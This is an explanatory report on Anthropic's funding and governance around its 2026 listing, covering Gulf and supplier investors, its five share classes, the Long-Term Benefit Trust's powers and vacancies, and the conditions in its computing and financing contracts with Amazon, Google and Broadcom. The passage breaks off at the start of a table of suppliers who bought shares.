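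The Intercept also found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. Ordinary office work would explain this, and the records contain no evidence of surveillance, but they show how an investor can also be a customer. If G42 ever wanted to use Claude for a purpose that Anthropic's rules forbid, Anthropic would have to refuse a company whose chairman also runs MGX, an Anthropic shareholder. That refusal would be a decision about Anthropic's mission, and hopes of another investment from MGX would make it harder.

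### How much the Gulf funds invested

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, invested first. Anthropic named it among the significant investors in the September 2025 round, less than two months after the memo. MGX helped lead the next round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) listed MGX again in the May round. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also took part in both of those rounds.

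| Date | Gulf investor | Deal | Amount | Known special rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC (Abu Dhabi) | Purchase from FTX's estate | $500 million | None; reportedly no vote |
| September 2025 | QIA (Qatar) | $13 billion round | Undisclosed | None |
| February 2026 | MGX (Abu Dhabi) and QIA | $30 billion round | MGX reportedly discussed "hundreds of millions"; QIA undisclosed | None |
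| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | $65 billion round | Undisclosed | None |

The UAE first invested in Anthropic in 2024, when ATIC bought a stake through FTX's bankruptcy at about a twentieth of the valuation at which MGX later invested. Mubadala, the fund connected to ATIC, also helped to launch MGX, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). EnterpriseAM overlooked ATIC's purchase when it described QIA as Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026.

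The only published figure for MGX's investment is "hundreds of millions" of dollars, from unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) while talks were still under way. Even $900 million, the top of that range, would have bought less than a quarter of one percent of the company and supplied only 3% of the February round. Bloomberg's sources expected the round to bring in more than $20 billion, and Anthropic raised $30 billion, so losing MGX's money would have made little difference. The Intercept, though critical, also thought the UAE's influence was probably limited.

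None of these funds is known to have a board seat or a veto. They may well hold voting shares, because non-voting shares now belong mainly to Anthropic's business partners, but their holdings are so small that their votes would make little difference.

So far, the purely financial deal seems to have worked roughly as Amodei intended, mostly because other investors were eager. In his memo, he had imagined a much larger investment. A fund that supplied $20 billion or $30 billion of the $100 billion he mentioned would be hard to replace in a bad year. Anthropic's cash reserve lowers that risk for now, but its computing commitments are much larger than the reserve, and sovereign wealth funds are among the few investors that could help cover them.

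MGX owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Large private investors often receive confidential reports on a company's finances and plans, so a shareholder in all three could learn that one was delaying a model while another was about to release one. Anthropic can limit what it tells such an investor only if it settles the terms before it takes the money.

### Backers who shared the mission

A founder might hope to avoid these problems by choosing investors who care about safety, as several of Anthropic's early backers did. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had funded work on AI safety for years before his stake in the company made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more commercial. He told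 The New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety" (quoted in Jacobine, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026).

Investors like Tallinn and Moskovitz want different things from a decision about the company's mission than investors who are also its suppliers. On November 20, 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. As Zinner explains, Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to lend it money to pay for that equipment. If Anthropic paused development, Broadcom could lose as a shareholder, as a supplier and perhaps as a lender. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power, are in a similar position. Tallinn and Moskovitz would lose money on their shares but might think the pause was worth it.

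An ordinary financial investor, such as a mutual fund, mainly wants the share price to rise. It will probably dislike a pause, but it seldom has anything to withhold except money, and another fund can usually replace it. Such investors can be easy to ignore while the company is doing well. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* that, at a 2026 meeting with investors and advisers, Amodei rejected a director's suggestion that Anthropic run a charm offensive to improve the public's view of AI. They write that his style frustrates some investors but that the money has kept coming.

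An investor's good intentions are a poor guide to where their money comes from. Bankman-Fried cared about AI safety, but his money was the most dangerous that Anthropic accepted, and a mutual fund with no views on AI safety would have been a safer choice.

Sympathetic investors may also have no way to hold the company to its mission. Moskovitz served as a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. By the time of the listing his stake was worth billions of dollars, and he was writing on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, was moving too fast for society to control. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and another early investor, had expected an interesting research lab. He told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company, "which he did not". Schmidt did not seem to mind, but neither man's early investment gave him the power to keep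 Anthropic as he had first imagined it.

Founders who withhold votes from all investors prevent their allies, as well as their opponents, from using votes to influence the company. That may still be the right choice, since an ally can change its mind, die or sell its shares. But the mission then depends on the founders and on whatever body elects the directors, because well-meaning shareholders can't vote to protect it.

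### Questions to ask before accepting an investor

- Whose money is this, and has anyone independent checked? An investor's reputation and stated values are not enough.
- What else does the investor own, sell or govern? If it has stakes in competitors, what confidential information will it receive? If it is also a customer, who will decide whether to refuse it service?
- Who could own these shares after a bankruptcy or a sale? Can the company reject a buyer, and will the shares gain votes when they change hands?
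- If the investor put nothing into the next round, how large would the gap be, and who would fill it?
- Would the company be willing to publish the investor's name and its own reasons for accepting the money? Staff and journalists may find out anyway.
- If the company is accepting this investor because it cares about safety, what could the investor actually do if the company stopped caring?

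## Keeping votes from investors through share classes, trusts and founder shares

A company that gives its investors no votes must still decide who elects its directors. Anthropic split that power between its co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's stock but cannot vote for any director. People who bought shares on the stock market can vote, but the founders can outvote them by voting together.

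This structure protects mission decisions very well from investors but less well from the founders, because only the trustees can overrule a united group of founders, and nobody yet knows how willing they are to do it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's "novel" structure, lists five classes of common stock. Zinner gives how many directors each group elects under the final version.

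| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
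| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on "certain limited matters" |

The general vote covers whatever Anthropic puts to its shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names the seven people behind the founder share (Class F): Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Ben Mann, long described as another co-founder, is not among them. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's reply that it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Co-founding Anthropic therefore does not by itself give someone a say over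 the founder share.

Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares that carry extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both hold such shares. That method suits one founder with a large stake, but Anthropic's seven founders divided their shares almost evenly. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven owned roughly 9% of the company at the listing.

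Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity. If their shares had carried ten votes each and the business partners' shares had carried none, the founders would have started with about 61% of the votes. After the donations they would have had about 22%, assuming the donated shares kept one vote each. The founder share avoids this drop because it carries 50.1% of the votes regardless of how much stock the founders own or how many new Class A shares the company issues. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of his or her stock and still help decide how the founder share votes. If all seven did so, they would own less than 0.2% of Anthropic and still hold a majority of the votes.

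Investors have grown used to unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that listed that year, 41% had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

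Ritter's figures seem to conflict with Wasserman's finding that private companies were worth less when their founders kept control, but the two studied very different companies. Wasserman's typical company had 26 employees, whereas Ritter counted only companies successful enough to list. Founders whose companies are in high demand among investors can insist on extra votes, so the high returns may come from the quality of the companies rather than from founder control. Ritter's figures do suggest that keeping votes from the public doesn't have to ruin a listing, and Anthropic's record sale supports that.

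### When every other shareholder opposes the founders

Suppose Anthropic holds back a profitable model because it fails a safety test. Shareholders who want the model released nominate rivals for the three board seats that the general vote fills. All outside holders of Class A shares vote for the rivals, and all the founders vote for the sitting directors.

| | Share of the company | Votes if every share had one | Votes under Anthropic's structure |
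|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | 9% | 9% | 57% |
| Amazon | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Google | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Other holders of non-voting shares | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Other holders of Class A shares | 57% | 57% | 43% |

Amazon's and Google's stakes come from the prospectus, as Zinner reports them. The other rows are estimates based on a total of about 18 billion shares. They include the non-voting shares that other suppliers bought at the listing and those Anthropic placed in its Public Benefit Fund, a pool of stock for charitable purposes. If suppliers also held older non-voting shares, the founders would have slightly more of the vote.

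With one vote per share, Amazon and Google alone could outvote the founders three to one. Under Anthropic's structure, the founders have about 57% of the votes, with 50.1% from the founder share and roughly 7% from their own Class A stock. They would still have a 50.1% majority if they sold all of that stock. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that they generally could not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

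Amazon and Google have no vote in this election and can only object. Either could sell its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, who would generally be able to vote them. But this would not give Class A shareholders more combined power, because all the Class A shares together would still have 49.9% of the vote.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the founder share, its votes are instead split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support the sitting directors, three support the rivals and one refuses to choose. If 70% of the Class A votes go to the rivals, so do 70% of the founder share's votes, and the rivals win by 70% to 30%.

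Outside shareholders could therefore choose three directors just when the founders are divided over whether to release a dangerous model. The rule gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences in private. A founder who wants to slow down must also consider that an open split may give the decision to people who want to move faster.

### When the trust and the founders disagree about a director

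Suppose the trustees want to fill one of their seats with a researcher who favors long delays, but the founders would prefer an executive known for fast growth. The founders' 57% of the general vote gives them no say in the choice, because only the trust's share (Class T) votes on that seat.

| | One of the trust's four seats | One of the other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees and the founders back different candidates | The trustees' candidate wins | The founders' candidate wins |
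| Every outside Class A holder backs the founders | The trustees' candidate still wins | The founders' candidate wins with all the votes |
| Every outside Class A holder backs the trustees | The trustees' candidate wins | The founders' candidate still wins, 57% to 43% |
| Votes cast by Amazon and Google | None | None |

According to Zinner, one of the trust's seats needs an additional approval, which the table omits. If that approval must come from the founders or the other directors, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own and must negotiate over the fourth. The trust's majority may depend on that seat, so anyone judging the structure needs to know who gives the approval.

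Amazon and Google also have little control over the trustees. The trust has five positions, and the existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they do not need either company's support to stay in office. Amazon and Google would have to rely on informal influence, mainly through the computing power that Anthropic buys from them.

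The trustees cannot order a delay directly. Popular AI notes that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company, elect directors who share their views and remove those who do not. If all four directors they elected supported a delay, the board could approve it four to three over the objections of the founders' directors. It could also replace the chief executive if he refused.

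The trust loses its majority when one of its seats is empty, as one was for months in 2026. If its three remaining directors vote against the three others, the result is a tie. Under the charter in force just before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties if he was a director without a conflict of interest, so he could have decided such a vote himself.

### The trust's slow route to a majority

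Anthropic created the trust's class of shares in 2023, when it completed its third large funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors who would weigh the public interest "at key junctures", when the effects of a decision could reach far beyond the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees would elect a growing number of directors over time. Investors were therefore buying into a company whose owners would lose control of the board in stages.

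Under the charter, the trust was to have the right to elect two of five directors in July 2024 and three of five that November, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a June 2024 post about the document. Holders of preferred stock would control one of the remaining two seats, and holders of voting common stock would control the other.

The trustees took much longer to put a majority on the board. By early 2026 the board had seven seats, and Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four of them to February. On April 14 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and software executive Jay Kreps. The trust's appointees seem to have first held a majority that day, 17 months later than originally scheduled.

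The trust lost its majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an account of the company's charter on the forum LessWrong. His seat was still empty on October 7, less than three weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus. During those months the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

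The trustees had the right to fill the seat, and nothing suggests that the founders kept it empty. Finding a director without business conflicts must be hard for a company of that size. But the trustees would probably have hurried if they had expected to need their majority soon. The delay suggests that they did not expect a serious dispute with management, or did not see the majority as urgent.

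The trust has had vacancies of its own. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He may have done nothing wrong in his seven months as a trustee, but trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and hoping for a senior job there gives a trustee a large financial interest.

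Four trustees were in office at the listing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defense and technology.

In 2023 Anthropic listed AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees would have, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. His point matters most for technical decisions, such as whether a model's test results justify a delay. The trustees would have to rely on experts, and many of the people who know Anthropic's models best work for the management the trustees are supposed to check. Independent staff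 or outside advisers could help. Experience of running large institutions is also useful to trustees, who may one day have to dismiss a chief executive.

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that "failsafe" provisions allowed stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, but it had not said how large. If Amazon, Google and a few funds could reach that majority, the trustees would have power only as long as those investors liked their decisions.

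An investor could also act more aggressively by buying enough stock to reach the threshold, abolishing the trust and installing managers who cared only about profit. The share price would rise, and the investor could then sell.

Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in June 2024 and found the voting thresholds for changing the provisions on the trust. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form", although he was slightly reassured to find nothing bad. He also thought the clauses protecting the trust's shares looked like a sincere attempt to give the trust some independence.

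By autumn 2026 the charter was stricter. The author "loops" found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. He reasoned that any power to abolish the trust must lie in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. He also found references to an unpublished voting agreement that he thought might restrict which directors the trustees could choose.

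Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, made the same complaint four days before the prospectus appeared. Anthropic was asking the public for money while the rules of the body that chose most of its directors were still largely secret.

The share structure adopted at the listing resolves much of the original worry about investors. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they cannot vote for an override. An outsider cannot buy a majority of the general vote on the stock market either, because the Class A shares together always carry less than a majority. An override that depends on the general vote now requires the founders' votes.

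Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founder share alone isn't enough, since it carries votes only on directors "other than the Class T directors". The founders also can't easily rewrite the charter by themselves, because in Delaware the board must normally propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. His reading therefore requires a special way to bypass the trustees.

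The employees' shares (Class E) make such a route plausible. They have no economic value, cannot be held by the co-founders and carry votes on only a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A company might well want its staff's agreement before changing its system of control, but it would have little reason to create such shares for routine resolutions. The older failsafe provisions also show that Anthropic always intended to leave some way to correct the trust if it went wrong.

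If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the size of the required majority matters a great deal. If the rule required two-thirds of the general vote as well as the employees' approval, the founders, with about 57%, would need fewer than a quarter of the other Class A votes. At 85%, they would need about two-thirds of those votes, and a few large funds could stop the plan. These percentages are only illustrations, and anyone assessing the company should find the real ones in the charter and the trust agreement before relying on the trust's independence.

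Employees might refuse to help the founders, since many joined because they cared about safety. But most own stock or hope to, and a trust that blocked a major model would threaten the stock's value. They also work for the founders, who would be asking for their support.

Some way of removing trustees is reasonable, because a self-appointing group of four or five people can become careless or be mistaken about what is safe, and nobody outside the group elected them. The best check would be a group that, unlike founders and employees, neither manages the company nor profits from its sales.

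### When investors regain votes

Amazon and Google keep the class vote that Delaware law guarantees on charter amendments that would harm their shares. By the estimates above, Amazon owns about 43% of Anthropic's non-voting shares and Google about 39%. Neither could block an amendment alone, but together they could block one that, for example, ended the right of these shares to become voting stock when sold.

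This gives Amazon and Google a small amount of formal control. They could not use it to force the release of a model, but if Anthropic needed to change the terms of the non-voting shares to raise money quickly, the two companies could ask for a concession in return.

The conversion of non-voting shares on sale matters little while the founder share exists, but it would matter much more afterwards. The founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in its holding company for 90 days, so at least five must leave first. Holders of Class A shares would then control the whole general vote and elect three directors.

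If Amazon then sold its entire stake to one unaffiliated buyer, that buyer would have about 18% of the general vote, though Amazon had none. A buyer that acquired both Amazon's and Google's stakes would have about 30% and be the company's largest voter, even though the founders had not chosen it. That would be enough to win many contested elections if some of the other shareholders did not vote.

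Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups once the founder share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, which slows down a hostile buyer. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders, which is presumably why Anthropic wants it.

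After the founders leave, the trust would still elect four directors, and its share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. If he is right, the trustees would gain the power that people often assume they already have. The founders' departure would also remove the only other group with enough votes to hold off investors, so a weak trust would become more dangerous.

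Anthropic has considered what would happen if someone who did not care about its mission came to hold the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but how much that would help depends on who could sue to enforce them.

### Who can sue over the mission

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. A reckless release could harm anyone, but only stockholders can sue the directors for failing to balance the charter's purpose against profit.

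Listing the company made it far easier to qualify. Stockholders had previously needed 2% of the shares, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Once the company was listed, they needed only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A wealthy critic, a small charity with an endowment or a group of employees could now meet the requirement.

Investors who think Anthropic is too cautious could also sue. Amazon and Google each own many times the required stake, and the threshold depends on ownership, not votes. Either could claim that the directors had given too little weight to the stockholders' financial interests when they delayed a model. The trust could not qualify with its single share, which has no economic value and is a tiny fraction of the total. It would have to remove the directors instead.

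Anyone who sued would find it difficult to win, because of the safe harbor the court applied in *Drakes Landing*. Anthropic's purpose is also broad enough to support opposite choices. A director could argue that delaying a release serves humanity by preventing harm, or that going ahead serves humanity by keeping a careful company at the frontier.

The wording of the stated aim has changed before. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the charters Stein-Perlman had collected and found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The later wording fits a concern about catastrophe better but is no easier to test in court.

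The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders that have held a large enough stake for long enough. This seems to be an ordinary feature of Delaware trusts rather than another way for investors to push the trustees aside, and it should matter only if the trustees break their own rules. A stockholder who merely disliked the trustees' choice of director would have no grounds to sue.

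### Whether control has moved to the founders

Critics quoted by Kahn before the listing objected that the trust and the founders' extra votes would leave public shareholders with little say. For a company founded on safety, limiting their say is largely the purpose of the arrangement. A more serious objection is that Anthropic took power from its investors and gave much of it to the founders, although its stated aim was to protect the mission.

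Before the listing, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to Anthropic's board, and holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. After the listing, the founder share could decide all three seats, so investors lost the one director they were guaranteed. The trust kept its right to elect four directors.

Anthropic's defense, given in its prospectus, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim has some merit. The founders set up the trust voluntarily and have promised most of their wealth to charity. If they had listed the company with one vote per share, mutual funds and other public investors would have chosen three directors, and most of those investors would have wanted growth.

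But the founders have commercial interests too. If they keep 20% of their stock, it will be worth about $28 billion at the listing price. They sold 23.65 million shares in the offering, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), for almost $2 billion. Two of them run the company and would have to explain a missed target to customers, staff and suppliers. Anthropic's roughly $900 billion of future commitments will put pressure on whoever is in charge, even founders with a secure majority.

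Keeping votes from investors also can't stop founders from changing their own minds. Anthropic's founders held back Claude's release in 2022, but by 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading, they would slow down only if the whole industry did. That change didn't require any investor to outvote them.

Anthropic's trust has real legal powers. Outside investors cannot remove a trustee by voting ordinary shares, and the founders cannot fill the trust's seats. But the trustees and founders are more closely connected than the share classes suggest. Trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. She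 therefore learns in advance whom the trustees intend to appoint to a body that oversees her.

Advance notice is not a veto, and trustees who work closely with management may understand the company better. But there is little evidence that the trustees are independent. They filled their seats late, lost their majority within weeks and left the gap open for months. One of them took a job with the company. They have not publicly overruled the founders, which could mean that they agreed with the founders' decisions or that they were reluctant to object.

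The objection is therefore about half right. Anthropic's structure leaves the founders in charge of the mission as long as they stay united and the trustees trust them. If that trust breaks down, the trustees can take over, provided that all four of their seats are filled and the founders and employees don't overrule them first.

Founders could bind themselves more tightly without giving investors any votes. They could publish the full trust and voting agreements, as loops urged. The charter could set a deadline for filling the trust's board seats and bar the chief executive from breaking ties while a seat is empty. Trustees could agree not to work for the company for several years after leaving the trust. Any vote to override the trust could require the consent of someone who neither works for the company nor owns shares in it.

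## Checking the contracts: funding conditions, vetoes and computing supply

Amazon and Google can't vote for any of Anthropic's directors. But Anthropic has promised to pay the two companies more than $230 billion for computing power, and both have offered it more financing, subject to conditions. A contract can give an investor much of the influence that non-voting shares don't, through vetoes, inside information and the right to hold back money. Anyone judging whether investors could change a mission decision has to read the contracts as closely as the share terms.

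### Rights that need no vote

Venture investors commonly ask for protective provisions that give them a veto over selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs, borrowing above a set limit and changing the charter. These vetoes are reasonable because founders who hold all the votes could otherwise pile up debt or issue themselves better shares. But investors who can veto borrowing can also end up deciding a question about safety.

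Suppose the investor in Quayside, the invented AI developer, holds non-voting shares and a right to approve any loan above $50 million. Quayside delays a dangerous model for six months and needs to borrow $100 million to fund the delay. The investor will approve the loan only if Quayside releases the model on schedule. The founders hold all the votes, but they can't borrow the money without giving up the delay. They could have avoided this by exempting loans that fund a delay the board has approved on safety grounds, or by having the veto expire after a few years.

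Information rights entitle an investor to see a company's accounts, budgets and sometimes forecasts. An ordinary fund uses these documents to value its shares, but a supplier that owns shares may also learn from a forecast that its customer is about to run short of cash and will accept worse terms.

A board observer has no vote but usually reads the directors' papers, and seldom owes the company a director's duties. An observer from a supplier could learn that a model had failed its tests weeks before the board decided what to do, giving the supplier time to lobby the chief executive. Companies therefore often reserve the right to exclude observers when the board discusses a conflict of interest. Google had neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to court documents that The New York Times reported on in March 2025.

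A right of first refusal lets an investor match an outsider's offer, usually for shares. It discourages other bidders, who may spend months on an offer only to see the investor take the deal. Suppliers sometimes get a similar right over future orders, which makes it harder for a company to switch to another supplier. For much of 2025, Microsoft had the first chance to provide any new computing capacity that OpenAI wanted.

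### Vetoes by private contract

Venture investors usually put their vetoes in the company's charter, which anyone can obtain from the state. In 2024, a dispute arose over whether a Delaware company could grant equally broad vetoes in a separate contract.

Around the time of its 2014 listing, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, that required his written approval for 18 categories of decision, which together covered nearly everything a board might do. A pension fund that owned shares sued. In February 2024, in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held the vetoes invalid. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the charter provides otherwise, and these vetoes were in a contract. Laster noted that the company could have achieved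 much the same result through its charter.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Since August 2024, Section 122(18) of the state's corporation code has let a company promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take specified actions without consent. The board must decide what the company should receive in return. The contract can't contain anything that would be unlawful in a charter, and the directors still owe their usual duties when they sign it and act under it. The new law did not apply to the lawsuit against Moelis, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling in January 2026 because it found that the pension fund had sued too late.

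Directors can therefore give away a veto without stockholder approval. An investor could ask Quayside to promise not to pause training for more than 30 days without the investor's consent. Before the new law, Quayside's lawyers could have argued that such a promise was unenforceable unless it was in the charter. That argument is now much weaker. If Quayside is private, outsiders may never learn of the promise.

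The same law could protect a company's mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) owns a share, so the company could in principle sign a contract requiring the trustees' consent before it releases a model that failed a safety test. The trustees have no such veto today.

No supplier is known to have a veto over Anthropic's releases. In the contracts that Anthropic published with its October 2026 prospectus, the leverage over the company comes mostly from conditional funding and from bills it must pay regardless.

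### Google's conditions

Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the further money depends on conditions in certain computing agreements with other companies and on targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets so far. Fortune (2026) reported a larger figure, saying that $30 billion depended on milestones.

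If Anthropic missed a revenue target because it withheld a dangerous model, Google would have the same right to defer its funding as if customers had preferred a competitor. Google also makes its own models, so it would gain sales while Anthropic's model was withheld.

How far revenue would have to fall is secret. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic had blacked out Google's revenue targets and the capacity levels that unlock Amazon's money. Securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial. An outside analyst can see that the condition exists but can't calculate how long a delay would trigger it.

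The listing cut the conditional money from $20 billion to $10 billion. Zinner reports that Google used an option to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the public, and that this purchase counted toward the $20 billion. Anthropic received that cash immediately and no longer has to meet any conditions for it. A company that expects to make an expensive safety decision should turn conditional promises into cash in this way while business is good.

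### Amazon's loans and its 12% cap

Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same preferred shares in April 2026 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. A delayed release would not by itself stop these payments, but a pause in training might lead Anthropic to take new capacity more slowly, which would delay the payments. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's statement that the offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", which would be around May 2029 if the listing counts as one.

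Amazon's earlier funding of Anthropic is worth far more. Amazon lent the money through interest-free convertible notes, of which $6.2 billion remained before the listing. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that these notes convert into 1.84 billion non-voting shares at about $3.37 each. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion.

Amazon could not convert all of the notes because its agreement limits it to 12% of Anthropic. Google's limit is 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits do not protect Anthropic from an investor that wants more stock. They are more useful to the investors, which may have regulatory or accounting reasons to keep their stakes small.

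Amazon chose not to waive its 12% cap, yet it owned 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the listing. The two companies probably measure the cap against a larger number of shares. Amazon's preferred shares alone converted into about 1.64 billion ordinary shares, or 12.4% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. If the cap had applied to that total, none of Amazon's notes could have converted, but notes for another 293 million shares did. Amazon's combined holding would be 12% of about 16.1 billion shares. Anthropic could reach that total by counting some of the shares it has promised but not yet issued, such as those under employees' stock options. Cape Fear Advisors counts 18.1 billion shares issued or promised in total.

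The unconverted notes represent another 1.55 billion shares. They convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. If they all converted at once, Amazon would own 23.6% of the company. Its financial interest in Anthropic is therefore much larger than its reported stake, and so is the block of shares that could gain votes if Amazon sold them.

Amazon can also collect its loans through set-off, which means subtracting what Anthropic owes it from what it owes Anthropic. Suppose $1 billion of the notes falls due when Amazon owes Anthropic $3 billion under their commercial agreements. Amazon can pay $2 billion and treat those notes as repaid. This puts Amazon ahead of Anthropic's other lenders, because it already holds money it would otherwise have to collect from Anthropic.

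Amazon has no reason to use this right while Anthropic's stock is valuable, because the remaining notes, with a face value of about $5.2 billion, could be converted into shares worth $128 billion. The right would matter if the stock collapsed, which is also when Anthropic would most need the cash.

### Broadcom as landlord, lender and shareholder

Broadcom leases AI chips to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion for the rent. Instead of paying that rent in cash, Anthropic gives Broadcom notes, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. According to Rijo, the rate is 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues the note during a "Breach Period" under the agreement.

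Over five years, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes would help Anthropic get through a costly delay by letting it postpone part of its largest bills. They would also leave it with more debt afterwards, and the higher rate would apply when it was already in trouble.

*Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

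### Suppliers who bought shares at the listing

Seven suppliers bought non-voting shares at the public price of $83 in a private sale on the day the listing closed. Anthropic (2026) put the sale at about $26 billion. The amounts come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Buyer | Amount paid | Other business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
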